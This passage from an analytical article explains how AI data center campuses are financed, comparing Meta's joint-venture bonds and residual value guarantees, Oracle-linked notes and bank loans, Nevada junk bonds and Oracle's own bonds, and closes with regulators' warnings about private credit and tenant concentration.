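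S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. That can be consistent with S&P's high rating for the bonds, since a guarantee can protect lenders even if Meta is unlikely to have to pay. But Moody's caution seems more sensible, because the appraisal was made when demand for AI computing was strong, and Meta would most likely leave after demand had weakened.

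Oracle gets much less accounting benefit from the Michigan leases. Their long fixed term means Oracle will have to put them on its balance sheet when they begin, and S&P already counts Oracle's future leases as debt. Oracle still benefits because the owners and noteholders put up the $16 billion instead of Oracle.

### El Paso

Meta used the Louisiana model again in July 2026, with BlackRock, which had bought bonds in the Louisiana deal, as its partner and co-owner. Meta (2026) describes an 80/20 venture with a four-year initial lease and four options to extend, for up to 20 years in total. The residual value guarantee starts at about $13 billion, slightly above the $12.5 billion of debt, and falls over time.

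The bonds mature in November 2048 and repay principal in installments, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026). The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026) reported that the borrower, Sopaipilla Investor, expected to raise another $1.3 billion in equity and receive $300 million in interest income.

That adds up to $14.1 billion, which is $2.9 billion more than BlackRock's $11.2 billion share (80%) of the $14 billion development cost. The extra money is probably for interest. Interest on the bonds is about $945 million a year, so $2.9 billion would cover roughly three years of it before there is enough rent to pay it.

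S&P gave the bonds a preliminary rating of A+, one notch below Meta's, because the campus is not part of the collateral. Sopaipilla owns a stake in the venture, not the buildings. Fitch expected to rate the bonds AA-. The Michigan issuer owns the campus directly, so its noteholders have a better claim on the property, but its tenant is less creditworthy.

Investors charged Meta's partner much more to borrow for El Paso than for Louisiana. The El Paso bonds sold at a yield of 7.534%, or 2.875 percentage points over Treasury bonds, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). The Louisiana bonds had paid 2.25 points over Treasuries. The wider spread accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in yield, and higher Treasury yields accounted for the rest. Investors ordered 1.6 times the amount of El Paso bonds for sale, compared with an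 average of nearly four times for bond sales that year.

Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) says that Meta's own credit had not deteriorated and that investors wanted more protection against the project's risks. Bloomberg puts more weight on the large supply of bonds from technology companies. The supply explanation is stronger because the El Paso lenders had nearly the same protections as the Louisiana lenders.

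Meta's involvement still lowered the El Paso bonds' yield. In late July, the Michigan notes yielded about 8.1%, over half a percentage point more than the El Paso bonds, even though the notes mature three years earlier.

Capacity also criticizes these deals for using bonds that last more than 20 years to finance chips that last three to five. That overstates the problem, since Meta's announcements describe the money as paying for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The first chips don't have to last until 2048 for the bonds to be repaid, but Meta or another tenant has to think the site is worth filling with new chips several times over.

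This form suits a tenant with excellent credit that will pay extra for the option to leave. It works for lenders as long as the tenant could make a very large payment in a bad year. Such a guarantee from Oracle would be worth much less, because Oracle might be short of cash when it wanted to leave.

### Bank loans for Oracle's other sites

The owners of the Michigan site skipped the construction loan that developers usually take out first. The developers of Oracle's sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico took out such loans and still have to replace them with longer-term debt.

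Bloomberg reported that about $23 billion of the $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin was for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which leaves roughly $15 billion for Wisconsin. Vantage Data Centers is developing the Texas campus. Two investment firms, Silver Lake and DigitalBridge, committed $3 billion of equity toward the campus's $25 billion cost, according to Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal*. That 12% equity share is close to the Michigan project's.

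The $18 billion New Mexico loan is for a campus that the *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* from Rep. Arrington's office links to the developer STACK. According to Power Progress, the terms under discussion in November 2025 were four years with two one-year extensions, at an interest rate 2.5 percentage points over SOFR. If SOFR were 3.7%, interest on the full loan would be about $1.1 billion a year. A one-point rise in SOFR would add $180 million a year, unless the borrower had hedged against it.

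On those terms, the loan falls due in late 2029, or in late 2031 with both extensions. Oracle's lease should have many years left by then, so new lenders would have rent to lend against. But if interest rates are higher, the same rent will support less debt. For example, if Oracle's rent could repay $18 billion over 15 years at 6.5% with a coverage ratio of 1.14, the same rent and coverage would support only $15.4 billion at 9%, about what the Michigan notes yielded in October. The owners would have to provide the other $2.6 billion or persuade the banks to wait for repayment.

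The owners accept the risk of a bad refinancing in return for the flexibility of a construction loan. This works best for a developer with enough spare equity to get through one.

Banks like floating rates and short loans because their own funding is mostly short-term. They also earn fees for arranging the debt. They planned to sell much of it, but selling the Oracle debt proved slow. A loan like this suits a bank that can sell it or is willing to hold it for six years.

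### Junk bonds for a data center in Nevada

SV RNO Property Owner 1, which belongs to the first fund of the developer Fleet Data Centers, sold bonds in February 2026 for a smaller data center in Storey County, Nevada. Fleet Data Centers (2026) announced $3.8 billion of bonds with a 5.875% coupon, due in March 2031. The bonds were rated Ba1, the highest junk rating on Moody's scale.

The tenant's credit is much better than that. Fleet describes the tenant as a company rated AA- with a market value above $3 trillion, on a triple-net lease of 197 months (more than 16 years). *Nvidia to lease data centre funded by US$3.8 bil of junk bonds*, by Seligson, Weinman and Gurumurthy, identified the tenant as Nvidia.

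The low rating probably reflects the risks of construction and refinancing. The borrower has to repay 2.5% of the original principal every six months. Even if those payments start in September 2026, at least $2.9 billion will be outstanding when the bonds mature. The lease should have at least 12 years left by then, which would make refinancing fairly easy if the building is finished and Nvidia is still a strong company.

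SV RNO also borrowed more per megawatt than the larger projects did. Its debt is about $19 million per megawatt of computing capacity, or $16.5 million per megawatt of total power the site can draw. The Michigan notes come to about $14 million per megawatt and the Louisiana bonds to $13 million.

Fleet's fund had planned to contribute about $620 million in equity, but strong demand let the borrower sell $150 million more bonds at the last moment and use the money to reduce that contribution. If the whole increase replaced equity, the owners put in about $470 million, or 11%.

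Developers can use this market without giving one anchor investor control over the terms, and they can refinance with cheaper investment-grade debt once the building is running. Buyers bear construction risk for a few years and then have a first-rate tenant. Borrowing costs can change quickly, though. Fleet also sold the $4.6 billion of Nevada junk bonds in late April, for a data center of the same capacity. Their coupon was 6.5% (Fleet Data Centers, 2026).

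Some projects have low investment-grade ratings, which place them between the junk bonds and the Meta deals. Clifford Chance compares two that the same sponsor brought to market about six weeks apart. In one, a large cloud company was the tenant. In the other, a cloud company only guaranteed an unrated tenant, and investors charged about 20 basis points more. The firm warns that timing and construction protections also differed. Even if the lease accounted for the whole gap, the gap would be small compared with the 62.5 basis points that Meta's spread widened in nine months.

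Finished data centers can also be financed with mortgage-backed bonds, and buyers of that debt take on no construction risk. In November 2026, Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million sale of such bonds to help it acquire a newly built Virginia data center that Amazon leases, according to *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026).

### Oracle's own bonds

A technology company can also borrow in its own name and spend the money however it likes. Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds this way on February 2, 2026. Demand set a record, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), largely because Oracle had announced the day before that it would also raise about $25 billion of equity that year.

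These bonds are much simpler than project debt. There is no lease to negotiate and no reserve for interest during construction, and buyers don't rely on the value of a building. If one data center is late, Oracle can still pay the interest from the rest of its business. But buyers have no collateral, and nothing stops Oracle from borrowing much more later.

Issuing its own bonds is usually the cheapest way for a company with strong credit to borrow. It is less attractive for a company rated close to junk, because each new bond weakens the credit behind its existing bonds. In February, Oracle could reassure investors only by also selling shares, which diluted its existing shareholders.

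Oracle had about $43 billion of debt financing in its 2026 fiscal year, and its landlords have also borrowed heavily against its leases. Capacity contrasts Meta, which borrows through separate companies, with Oracle, which borrows directly, but this leaves out the landlords' debt. The Next Web puts the debt of Oracle's partners in Michigan, Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico at $72 billion. The reported loans and notes add up to $70 billion, so the $72 billion probably includes the Michigan equity by mistake.

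### From banks to funds and insurers

AI data center and project financing rose from $15 billion in roughly the first ten months of 2024 to $125 billion in the same period of 2025, according to UBS figures in Reuters' *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expects about half of the money to come from outside the large cloud companies, mostly as debt.

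Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans that funds and other non-bank lenders negotiate directly with borrowers. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected private credit's role to grow rapidly as investment outgrew companies' operating cash flow. AI companies accounted for over a third of private credit deals in 2025, according to a Financial Stability Board report covered in The Guardian's *Global finance watchdog warns over private credit industry fuelling AI boom* (2026).

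BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026) described deals like the one in Louisiana as "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly stay off the tenant's balance sheet. It also noted that the deals tie the large cloud companies more closely to private credit funds and insurers.

Moving this debt away from banks has advantages. A life insurer that owes pensions in the 2040s can hold a bond until 2045 without the risk that depositors will withdraw their money. Losses on a data center are also less likely to stop a bank from lending to other businesses.

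Banks remain involved because they lend to the funds and companies that hold data center debt. Suppose a bank sells a $500 million data center loan to a fund and lends the fund $300 million against it. The fund takes the first $200 million of losses, and the bank is exposed to losses beyond that. The Financial Stability Board counts about $220 billion of drawn and undrawn bank credit lines to private credit, according to Shaping Tomorrow, while commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. These figures cover all of private credit, so the part tied to data centers is smaller.

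According to the BIS, trouble could spread if a borrower struggles to refinance, private lenders lend less when markets are weak, or a guarantor has to pay. The New Mexico loan is exposed to the first two risks. Meta's residual value guarantees are the clearest example of the third.

In April 2026, the IMF also described the large cloud companies' growing use of public and private debt. It warned that war in the Middle East could raise inflation, tighten funding and strain private credit and AI borrowers, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. In July, the Bank of England found that weaknesses in credit markets, including private credit, had persisted and in some cases intensified since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

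The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that market professionals surveyed in spring 2026 named debt-financed AI spending among their concerns. This is weaker evidence, since the survey covered 20 people and doesn't represent the Fed's own view.

These warnings are mostly about the total amount of debt and the links between lenders. A more immediate problem for an investor who holds several of these deals is that they share the same tenants. An insurer could own Michigan notes, part of a Texas loan and an ordinary Oracle bond, and its records would list three borrowers. If each had a 4% chance of default in a year, all three would default in about one year out of 16,000 if the risks were independent, but in one year out of 25 if they all defaulted whenever Oracle did.

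PIMCO was the largest buyer of the debt in both Michigan and Louisiana, so its exposure was split between two tenants, Oracle and Meta. But a collapse in demand for AI computing could both bankrupt Oracle and give Meta a reason to leave Louisiana.
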